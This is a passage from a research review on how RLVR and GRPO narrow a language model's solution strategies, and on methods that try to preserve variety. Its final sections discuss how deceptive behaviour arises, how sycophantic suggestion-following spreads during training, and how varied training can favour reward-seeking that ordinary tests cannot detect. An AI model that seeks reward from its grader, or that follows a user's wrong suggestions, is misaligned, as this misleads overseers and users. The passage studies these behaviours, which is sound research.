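Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, on simplifying logic circuits. They represented the gates with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't recognise them by name. SFT taught it to remove one gate at a time. A solution counted only if every step was valid. After GRPO, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that needed merged steps when given 16 attempts, while the SFT model rarely solved any within 1,024.

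The model's new skill also generalised, but only to steps similar to those it had needed in training. In seven of the nine circuits where it was possible, the model applied one merged step that training had never required, but which closely resembled two that it had. The model never used a structurally different rule, which simplifies "(X and Y) or X" to "X", although it had 11 opportunities.

These results don't rule out narrowing, because Abdulsalam and colleagues counted new kinds of step, not how many ways the model could solve each problem. A model could discover a merged step and then use it every time.

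### When a model knows the parts but can't combine them

A model can know every step and still fail to learn how to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 52710 into 27105 and then 57105. The test problems combined two to four operations. Qu gave worked examples of combinations to some versions of each model before GRPO. The table gives pass@1 percentages before and after GRPO.

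| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly on its own. Without combined examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO, presumably because they never succeeded and so received no reward. Gemma had also failed every test problem in 64 attempts, but Qu later found that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for Gemma to start learning. A score of zero on a test set therefore doesn't prove that RLVR has nothing to reinforce.

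After GRPO, that Gemma model's pass@64 was 50.0%, barely above its pass@1 of 47.6%. Within each run, it must have solved a given problem almost every time or almost never. Its coverage had still risen from zero, so RLVR can expand what a model solves while leaving little variation in results between attempts.

Other studies differ on how readily models learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning strongly improved separate mathematical skills, but the models usually failed problems that required two of them together. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no improvement on chains of three to five subproblems unless SFT had included chains of two. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the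 separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more success on Countdown, where their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to use expressions with new structures. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and still struggled when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b + (c × d)).

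A model may find some apparently new solutions without learning a new way to combine steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes long solutions possible by improving the individual steps. If a solution has five independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes all five in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes them in 77%. On a longer problem, the same improvement could make a previously unobserved solution appear regularly.

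### Rare correct moves in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to track good and bad choices together. They pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. The model earned a reward only if every move in a puzzle was correct. For each position, they used 128 reasoning traces to estimate how likely the model was to choose each legal move.

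If GRPO only sharpened the model's probability distribution over moves, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to a fixed power. This formula fitted only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, GRPO mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the most probable, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

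Shen and colleagues describe the rare correct moves as nearly absent before GRPO, but the 5% threshold is high enough to include moves the model would sample fairly often. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts. Many positions have about 30 legal moves, so choosing uniformly at random would give each move a probability of only about 3%. GRPO was often finding the right move among a small number of options, which is easier than inventing a procedure.

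In the larger models, pass@1 improved while pass@16 stayed nearly flat, because gains on some puzzles came with stronger mistakes on others. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than GRPO did with the same amount of computation. In the two runs whose traces were examined closely, the models considered more alternatives within each response but did not search deeper.

### Why the experiments disagree

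Much of the disagreement comes from what the tasks reward. GSM8K problems can be solved in any of the three formats in *Echo Chamber*, so a model that drops two of them loses little reward. In *Select and Improve*, a model that drops either strategy can no longer solve nearly half the problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues' token limit makes the old procedure fail on harder problems, so the reward favours a new one. RLVR is therefore more likely to preserve or create a strategy if some training problems require it, and more likely to discard one if other strategies solve the same problems. Most mathematics benchmarks don't record which problems require which strategy, so researchers can't easily use them to tell whether RLVR has preserved, created or discarded a strategy.

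The strategies a model starts with limit what the reward can reinforce. The model must succeed at least occasionally, and it may need to have practiced combining steps as well as learned each one. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested such preparation on synthetic reasoning tasks. With the same total computation, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

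Results also depend on training length. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned to choose between its two strategies in about 40 steps, while in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment merged steps took thousands of iterations to become common. The models and batches differ too much to compare these counts directly, but a study that stops training early could easily find selection and miss a new strategy that would have appeared later. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, reward stayed near zero for a long period before accuracy abruptly approached 100%. This supports the argument behind ProRL that some gains need prolonged training. In *Echo Chamber*, however, the later part of training reduced pass@64.

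Nearly all the RLVR experiments in this section used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and many used much smaller ones. Their failures don't establish a limit on what AI systems can discover. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, which had been an open problem in complexity theory since the late 1970s. But both companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, so we can't attribute the proofs to RLVR alone.

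## Changing the recipe to keep more strategies

RLVR can reinforce a strategy only if it appears in a successful rollout, so a model that narrows early may be unable to learn from problems it meets later. Suppose a problem can be solved only with swaps. If the model uses swaps in 20% of its rollouts and succeeds in half of those, 57% of groups of eight rollouts will contain a correct solution. If earlier training has cut the use of swaps to 2%, only 8% of groups will contain one. The remaining groups give no learning signal. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the rollouts, the rewards, the regulariser or the training problems.

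### Narrowing on solved problems spreads to unsolved ones

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with RLVR and counted how many training problems each run had solved at least once. They gave the base models the same number of attempts. The RLVR runs solved problems faster at first, but the base models eventually had solved more.

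This is surprising because RLVR gets no reward signal from a problem the model has never solved. The model would fall behind its base model only if training on some problems changed how it handled others. The trained models gave fewer different final answers to unsolved problems than their base models did, and Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on one answer for solved problems also makes a model less varied on unsolved ones.

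A drop in careless mistakes could explain why the runs produced fewer different wrong answers, but not why they solved fewer problems in total. The count covers only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the models also lost methods.

### Accuracy and entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the same problem in terms of token entropy. They trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance, as Cui and colleagues report. They fitted the relationship with

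R = −a·e^H + b

where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Once entropy reaches zero, performance can't rise above b − a.

The formula matches the two percentages well. If entropy starts at 0.37, which *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports for its own model before training, then losing 73% of it should bring 76% of the possible gain. But e^H is almost linear over such a small range, so the formula adds little beyond performance rising in proportion to the entropy lost. Entropy and performance also both change fastest early in training, so a good fit doesn't prove that a model has to lose entropy to gain performance. Changing the entropy directly would be a better test of that.

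Cui and colleagues used two methods to slow the loss of entropy. Entropy falls fastest when training reinforces tokens that are already probable, so both methods target the few tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves those tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, GRPO averaged 45.8% with Qwen2.5-32B, Clip-Cov 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points.

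Later results are less favourable. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with GRPO and Clip-Cov. Over six mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 42.5% and Clip-Cov 42.3%. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that their accuracy rankings don't follow their entropy rankings. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. DAPO scored highest on that test, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 than DAPO, at 94.0% against 92.6%.

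In the same study, the larger model's MATH-500 accuracy with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses reached the token limit without giving a readable answer. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most updates contained no reward signal and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, and the model never recovered.

Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to solving problems. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limits on how far an update can raise or lower a probability affect entropy even when the rewards are random. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes one run that kept its entropy but had erratic accuracy, and others that improved usefully with low entropy. Keeping entropy high may help some runs, but it doesn't guarantee that a model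 keeps several methods.

### Changing the rollouts

Wang and colleagues' Group Pattern Selection Optimization (GPSO) prompts the model to use different reasoning patterns during training. The model attempts each problem eight times under each of four instructions: direct solution, reflection and verification, exploring multiple solutions, and one called "adaptive". GPSO keeps only the eight attempts from the most accurate pattern, breaking ties in favor of the pattern with the shortest valid trace. It then applies GRPO to those attempts with the instruction masked, so that the model learns to produce such responses from the problem alone.

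Wang and colleagues trained four models this way on about 17,000 competition problems. Gains in average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B to 3.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These gains are over the starting models, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training rather than the patterns. A separate experiment has a control with ordinary rollouts. The table gives average accuracy on the two AIME exams and GPQA, in percent.

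| Training | Nemotron 1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary rollouts, KL penalty | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Four patterns without selecting the best, KL penalty | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| GPSO, KL penalty | 43.9 | 45.2 |
| GPSO, no KL penalty | 46.3 | 47.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute gains of 5.3 and 2.3 points to using several patterns, but they compared GPSO without a KL penalty to ordinary rollouts with a KL penalty. When both have the penalty, the gains are 2.9 and 0.4 points. Both methods used 32 rollouts per problem. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on all four patterns worked better than selecting the best one.

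The models didn't become much more varied. On AIME 2024, Nemotron 1.5B's dominant pattern, reflection and verification, rose from 87.5% to 90.0% of its responses. On AIME 2025, the share that explored multiple solutions rose from 10.0% to 15.6%. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model also explored multiple solutions more often on both exams, by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

There is some evidence that GPSO improved the models' choice of pattern. Before training, instructing the models to use one of the three patterns matched or beat the default of no instruction in seven of eight comparisons (two models on four benchmarks). After training, the default was best in all eight, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. But GPSO trains the models to respond without an instruction, which could also explain this result. The models also got better at carrying out the patterns. When Wang and colleagues requested a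 specific pattern on the AIME exams, accuracy was higher after GPSO in 10 of 12 cases.

GPSO's update rule may limit how much a model learns about choosing a reasoning pattern. GPSO computes advantages only among the eight rollouts it keeps, and these advantages always sum to zero. Suppose all eight explore multiple solutions and five are right. The update favours the five over the other three, but its effects on what all eight share, including the decision to explore, roughly cancel out. If exploring succeeds eight times out of eight and reflection only four times, GPSO selects exploring but gets no learning signal, because all eight rewards are equal. Comparing rollouts across patterns would avoid this problem.

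Another way to vary the rollouts is to take them from a different model. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one on AIME problems at 32 or more attempts. So they generate most of the early rollouts with a small, fixed model and gradually switch to the larger model being trained. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the small model, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than with ordinary GRPO, and generating the rollouts took less computation.

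Xu and colleagues argue that this works better than raising the temperature, which adds randomness at every token. If each token has a 1% chance of departing from the model's usual response, fewer than 1% of responses will still match it after 500 tokens, and the later steps may no longer fit the earlier ones. A smaller model differs consistently from the larger one throughout a response. However, their evidence that the smaller model uses more varied strategies is its higher pass@k, which lucky guesses can also raise on AIME.

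### Rewarding less common answers

Song and colleagues tried to restore variety by adding a bonus for answers the model had rarely given. The bonus is the smaller of 1 and 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has already given that answer to the problem. The model solved more of the training problems, but its test results did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to known wrong answers hurts generalisation.

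Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better, because common answers then receive a penalty. With a constant of 0.5, the model gets a bonus for answers it has given fewer than four times and a penalty for those it has given more than four times. Another version penalises an answer for appearing several times in the same group. Across three random seeds, both versions generally beat GRPO on test problems for k up to 32. Giving a bonus to answers that appeared only once in the group, instead of penalising repeats, made no meaningful difference.

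The penalty increased variety only on unsolved problems. In groups of eight, the number of different answers rose from 4.81 with GRPO to 5.39 on unsolved problems, but stayed at 2.28 on solved ones. This follows from the design, because correct solutions share a final answer and so count as repeats even when their methods differ.

### Dividing the reward among correct solutions

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, aim to give more credit to correct solutions that differ from the rest of the group. Their method, Group Cooperative Policy Optimization (GCPO), converts each response into an embedding and calculates a value for the set of correct responses:

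v = log det(I + ηL)

L contains the similarities between the correct responses' embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and η is a constant. If m correct responses are identical, v is log(1 + ηm). If the m embeddings are instead all at right angles to each other, v is m log(1 + η), which is larger. GCPO then calculates how much each response adds to v, averaged over every order in which the responses could join the set. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in a team. GCPO divides the group's total reward in proportion to these values.

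Suppose five of eight rollouts solve the pens and notebooks problem by algebra, one solves it by swaps and two are wrong. Let η be 1, and suppose the embeddings are identical within a method and at right angles between methods. The five algebra solutions together contribute ln 6, or 1.79, which is 0.36 each. The swap solution contributes ln 2, or 0.69. The six correct answers earn the group a total reward of 6, and GCPO gives 0.87 of it to each algebra solution and 1.67 to the swap solution.

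| Rollout | GRPO advantage | GCPO advantage, methods at right angles | GCPO advantage, similarity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five by algebra | +0.58 | +0.23 | +0.49 |
| One by swaps | +0.58 | +1.83 | +0.99 |
| Each of two wrong | −1.73 | −1.48 | −1.71 |

With GRPO, the five algebra solutions have a combined advantage of 2.89 and the swap solution has 0.58, so the update favours algebra, which is already more common. With GCPO, if the two methods have clearly separate embeddings, the totals are 1.14 for algebra and 1.83 for swaps, so the update favours swaps. But real solutions to the same problem would probably have similar embeddings. If the similarity between the two methods is 0.9, the totals are 2.43 for algebra and 0.99 for swaps, so algebra still pulls ahead, but more slowly than with GRPO.

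GCPO also keeps training on problems that the model always solves. If all eight rollouts are correct, but seven use algebra and one uses swaps, GRPO makes no update. GCPO, if it treats the two methods as orthogonal, gives the swap solution an advantage of +2.65 and each algebra solution −0.38. This could protect rare methods. However, if all eight use algebra and differ only in wording, dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into advantages of ordinary size. Song and colleagues avoid this by giving no bonus when every answer in a group is right.

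Chen, Liang and colleagues trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models with both GRPO and GCPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was higher with GCPO, at 35.3% versus 28.4% for the smaller model and 46.9% versus 39.3% for the larger one. GCPO also had a higher pass@k at every k up to 64, and each training step took only about 1% longer.

The GRPO baseline may be weak, though, because GRPO training left MATH-500 accuracy slightly below the base model's at both model sizes (57.4% against 57.6%, and 64.0% against 64.8%). The AIME scores for the base models, GRPO and DAPO may also come from a single attempt per problem. The paper describes averaging 16 attempts, but each of these scores corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. If there was only one attempt, GCPO's 15-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 with the larger model would amount to four or five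 problems.

In GCPO's ablations, removing the rule that only correct responses can earn credit lowered pass@1 from 49.0% to 43.6%, although a language model still rated the responses nearly as diverse (2.47, compared with 2.58). Variety among wrong responses is therefore a poor target. A simple bonus added to the usual reward came close to the full method, with a pass@1 of 48.2% and a pass@16 of 64.8%, compared with 49.0% and 66.5%, so most of GCPO's benefit may not depend on its more elaborate way of dividing credit.

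### Asking for a different method

When all eight of the model's rollouts on a problem are correct, *ROAM-GRPO* (Duan and Thomson, 2026) prompts it with the first 300 characters of one solution and asks for a genuinely different approach. A separate language model with 9 billion parameters checks the reasoning and judges how different the method is. The model being trained then learns to imitate the most distinct valid solution. It also learns to imitate the shortest of its original solutions so that it doesn't forget its usual method. Other problems receive ordinary GRPO updates.

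Duan and Thomson trained Qwen3.5-2B on 1,000 of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. They tested it on 400 held-out MATH problems and 400 harder problems from Omni-MATH. In a delayed version, they ran ordinary GRPO for 5,000 steps before introducing the new method.

ROAM-GRPO had lower single-attempt accuracy than GRPO. At step 6,000, it scored 55.5% on MATH, compared with 69.7% for GRPO, and 14.4% on Omni-MATH, compared with 20.5%. Its best pass@16 on MATH was also slightly lower, at 89.8% compared with 91.0%. On Omni-MATH, its best pass@16 was higher, at 43.2% compared with 41.3%, and the delayed version reached 46.0%.

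In the last result, the delayed version solved 38 Omni-MATH problems that GRPO missed, while GRPO solved 19 that the delayed version missed. For a single fixed pair of models, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But Duan and Thomson picked each method's best checkpoint using the same test problems, and the delayed version's pass@16 fluctuated afterwards, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

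They also counted methods directly, using Claude Opus 5.5 to sort responses from the end of training by core strategy, ignoring differences in wording. No human checked these labels. Among correct responses, ROAM-GRPO used 0.25 more methods per problem than GRPO on MATH, and the delayed version used 0.10 more on Omni-MATH. On MATH, ROAM-GRPO may have had fewer correct responses to count, which would make its lead an underestimate. Among all responses, the differences were much larger (0.84 and 0.65), so much of the new variety consisted of methods that failed.

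### Changing the divergence

Li and colleagues blame mode collapse on reverse KL divergence and propose Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO) as an approximation to forward KL. For a group of rollouts with rewards rᵢ, the target share of each rollout is

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σ exp(rⱼ/α)

where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO calculates the model's own shares, qᵢ, in a similar way from the average log-probability per token, so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage. It then adds λ times the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to GRPO's loss.

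The target sets a share for each rollout rather than each method. In the pens and notebooks group above, with α = 1, each correct rollout gets 15% and each wrong one 5%. Algebra gets 74% in total and swaps gets 15%, so algebra keeps its five-to-one lead. DMPO may raise the probability of an unusual correct response, but that response could be unusual only in its wording.

Li and colleagues attribute collapse to GRPO implicitly targeting the single response with the highest reward. This explanation fits tasks with right-or-wrong rewards less well, because all correct responses tie for the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis also casts doubt on forward KL as a remedy.

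Li and colleagues mainly tested DMPO on optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through several cities, where some valid solutions are better than others. Their main score compares the quality of the model's solution with that of a conventional solver's and counts invalid solutions as zero. GRPO scored 38.4% and DMPO 43.1% on problems presented as images, and 40.1% and 43.9% on text versions. Average accuracy on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks was 42.5% for GRPO and 44.5% for DMPO.

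These results show better solutions but don't establish that they were more varied, because Li and colleagues infer from the quality scores that the model kept exploring and did not count how many different solutions it found. The DMPO model had lower entropy than the GRPO model. The choice of divergence doesn't clearly explain the gain. Replacing the squared difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, gave 38.6% on the image problems, almost the same as GRPO's score. Using the matching term without GRPO's objective gave 38.5%.

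### Changing the training problems

A bonus for variety has little effect on a problem that the model can't solve by any method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) combines a small amount of teaching with RLVR to make such problems useful for training. In each of three rounds, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times, repeated with three random seeds. The researchers then choose 10 problems that the model solves only after many attempts and 10 just beyond its ability, and fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to them. Finally, they run GRPO on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that most groups fail.

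They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on both AIME exams and MATH-500. Compared with the base models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. The contrast was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary RLVR but rose to 88.0% with the curriculum.

After training with the curriculum, the five models solved a total of 226 problems that their base models had failed in 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved problems fell from 538 to 350, so the models must also have lost 38 that they had previously solved. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that all six of their models lost more problems than they gained after ordinary RLVR.

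Ordinary RLVR sometimes did better than the curriculum. With Qwen3-8B, it had a higher pass@1 on MATH-500 (46.2% against 34.4%) and a slightly higher pass@256 (96.4% against 94.8%). It also scored higher on both measures on AIME 2025.

Some of the gains may not come from new strategies. In this study, Qwen3-8B starts with a pass@1 of zero on AIME 2024 and 20.3% on MATH-500, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 76.7% and 96.0% for the same model in thinking mode. The gap suggests that the test settings, such as the response limit or the thinking mode, lowered the model's starting scores, so training could have raised them partly by teaching it to finish or format its answers.

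The teacher also adds information that ordinary RLVR lacks. Imitation alone widened coverage in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so a fair test would include a model trained on the same teacher solutions without the curriculum.

### How well the gains hold up

A method that preserves useful variety should raise pass@k at large k without lowering pass@1, using a similar amount of training compute. Researchers should also measure variety by counting distinct solution methods rather than different wordings. None of these studies convincingly meets all of these conditions.

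| Method | pass@1 | pass@k at larger k | Training cost | Measure of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty (Song and colleagues) | Usually higher than GRPO | Higher up to k = 32 | Same number of rollouts | Different final answers |
| GPSO | 0.8 to 3.2 points above the starting models | Not reported | 32 rollouts per problem, as in the control | Labelled reasoning patterns |
| GCPO | 6.9 and 7.6 points above GRPO | Higher up to k = 64 | About 1% more time per step | Word overlap and a language model's score |
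| ROAM-GRPO | Lower than GRPO | Slightly lower on MATH, higher on Omni-MATH at k = 16 | Extra rollouts and a judge | Methods counted by a language model |
| DMPO | 2.0 points above GRPO in mathematics | Not reported | One extra loss term | Inferred from solution quality |
| Curriculum | Higher than the base models on average | 9.8 points above the base models at k = 256 | Repeated sampling and a teacher | None besides pass@k |

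ROAM-GRPO has the most direct count of methods but also the clearest loss of accuracy. VEPO increased both accuracy and the number of strategies, though that comparison covered only one model. GCPO's reported results look the best, but they need a stronger GRPO baseline and a human-checked count of methods.

All these methods should also be compared with simpler options, such as Zhou and Li's layer averaging, which requires no further training. A new training method that takes a lot of compute should at least outperform layer averaging.

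## What narrowing means for predicting a model's behaviour

A model that relies on fewer approaches should be easier to predict, but the benefit depends on the question. Narrowing mostly helps a user who wants to know how a finished model will tackle the next problem. It is less help to a developer who wants to know which behaviour a training run will favour, and it can mislead a safety tester who wants to know whether a model could still do something the tester has never seen it do.

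The evidence on narrowing comes largely from small models solving mathematics problems and puzzles. Developers and testers usually care about conduct, such as whether a model keeps a promise or goes along with a user's mistake. Few experiments have tested whether the results also apply to conduct.

### How a model will tackle the next problem

By Wang and colleagues' count, Nemotron 1.5B reflected and verified in 87.5% of its traces on AIME 2024, but its accuracy on the exam was only 53.3%. A forecaster would therefore have been right far more often by always predicting that reasoning pattern than by always predicting a correct answer.

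Predictions about form can also fail when the problems change. In *Select and Improve*, a model used forward reasoning in about 90% of its responses because about 90% of the problems suited it. Someone who knew only that share and always predicted forward reasoning would have been wrong on nearly all the remaining problems. In template collapse, an agent's reasoning is about as easy to predict without the input as with it, so predicting the reasoning correctly does little to help predict how the agent will handle a particular case.

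If training has pushed the model's success rate on each problem towards 0 or 1, the result of one attempt at a problem becomes a good guide to the next. But agreement between attempts becomes a poor sign that the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a user takes the majority answer from five attempts. If the model has an independent 70% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, most of the five will be right about 84% of the time. If it instead always solves 70% of the problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the rest, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the five attempts agree even when they are wrong.

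Models that share a habit make the same errors when the habit leaves out a step that the problem needs. On Chen, Li and Zou's triangle problem, a model that doesn't check that all three sides differ will answer seven instead of five. If it then rechecks only the triangle inequality, it will confirm the wrong answer, and so will a second model with the same habit.

If two models each fail on 20% of problems for unrelated reasons, both fail on 4%. If a shared habit causes three-quarters of each model's failures, both fail on about 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because experiments on narrowing have mostly compared a model with its own earlier versions rather than comparing the errors of different models.

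### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts, even across different models. In its best-known example, responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" reportedly fall into just two clusters.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The researchers plotted and clustered the responses themselves and had a language model label what each one compares time to. None of these methods supported the two-cluster description. They also object to the baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same question will usually be more alike than that, just as any two solutions to the pens and notebooks problem mention pens. Some of the effect remained in their analysis,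 and they do not settle whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that the remedy must come from training.

Even clearly similar responses would not show that RLVR caused the similarity, because models share much of their pretraining text and some learn from the same teacher models. Metaphors also have no correct answer, so comparing them can't show whether models make the same mistakes. Testing that would require comparing the models' errors on questions with correct answers.

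### How traits spread during training

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wrote in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that we cannot predict what the next generation of models will do from tests of current ones. It now prioritises studying how deceptive behaviour arises. One approach is to follow a trait through training and ask why it becomes more or less common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for this. A trait is anything that one can score, such as whether a response follows a user's suggestion. Let s be a response's score and T the average score over all the model's responses. Let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

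ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance is positive if the step favours responses with the trait. The last term accounts for changes in the score itself and is zero when the score depends only on the text. Biologists call the full equation the Price equation, and use it to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses follow the user's suggestion. Of these, 75% are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct response by 1.09 and of every wrong one by 0.89. The share of responses that follow the suggestion becomes 0.15 × 1.09 + 0.05 × 0.89 = 20.8%. The increase, 0.008, is the covariance between following the suggestion and the multiplier. The trait has spread even though the reward depended only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues call such a trait a hitchhiker.

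The equation follows from the definitions, so an experiment can test only how well samples estimate its terms. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation for reasoning strategies under RLVR, in which a response's probability grows at a rate proportional to its current value.

To test the approach on behaviour, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options and a suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then gave the models 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Suggestions had almost no influence on models that had trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions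 at all. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the change was within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always determines the answer.

With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion that is right half the time is a useful shortcut for a weak model. But a model that follows every suggestion gets only half its training problems right, while one that does the arithmetic could get them all. In that condition, training seems to have produced a strategy better than guessing but far from the best. This is some of the most direct evidence that narrowing can affect conduct as well as method, although the model was tiny and the task was arithmetic.

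The equation can explain changes only after they happen, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. Soubki and colleagues say their method does not forecast a training run. In an experiment that comes closer to forecasting, they tracked 15 internal features (recurring patterns in a network's activity) while training Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K. Features correlated with higher reward before training generally became stronger, and those correlated with lower reward generally became weaker. But the changes levelled off after about three to five of the 20 steps, while accuracy kept rising. The initial correlation therefore indicated the direction of a change but not its size.

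Performance may be easier to forecast than behaviour. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a single dominant component of the weight changes recovers more than 99% of the gains in reasoning performance and evolves almost linearly during training. A developer could use this to estimate a model's later score, but could not tell from the score alone which strategy produced it.

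### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common and describes them quantitatively with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (types of task, each with its own way of assigning reward). One such strategy is seeking reward for its own sake.

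Training in more environments could weaken specialised habits relative to a general strategy. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, all 10,000 can reinforce a habit that helps only there. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, only 100 can reinforce that habit, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that helps everywhere. This count ignores how much each strategy helps and how far learning in one environment carries over to others.

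*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the starting point, along with "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which early advantages grow. In both papers' models, a strategy's initial probability affects the outcome, as the pretraining mix did in *Echo Chamber*.

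*Select and Improve* found that training on a varied set of problems preserved two strategies. This seems to conflict with the prediction, but neither strategy worked well on both kinds of problem. Variety should protect specialised strategies unless a general one earns as much reward, in which case it may speed up their loss. Reflection and verification might be such a general strategy, because a model can check its work on almost any problem. That would help explain why it is so often the default pattern, but it applies the theory to reasoning patterns, where it hasn't been directly tested.

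### Testing for reward-seeking

A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores its responses, will reward. This is hard to detect with ordinary tests because, if the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model will behave the same way as one that follows the developers' intentions.

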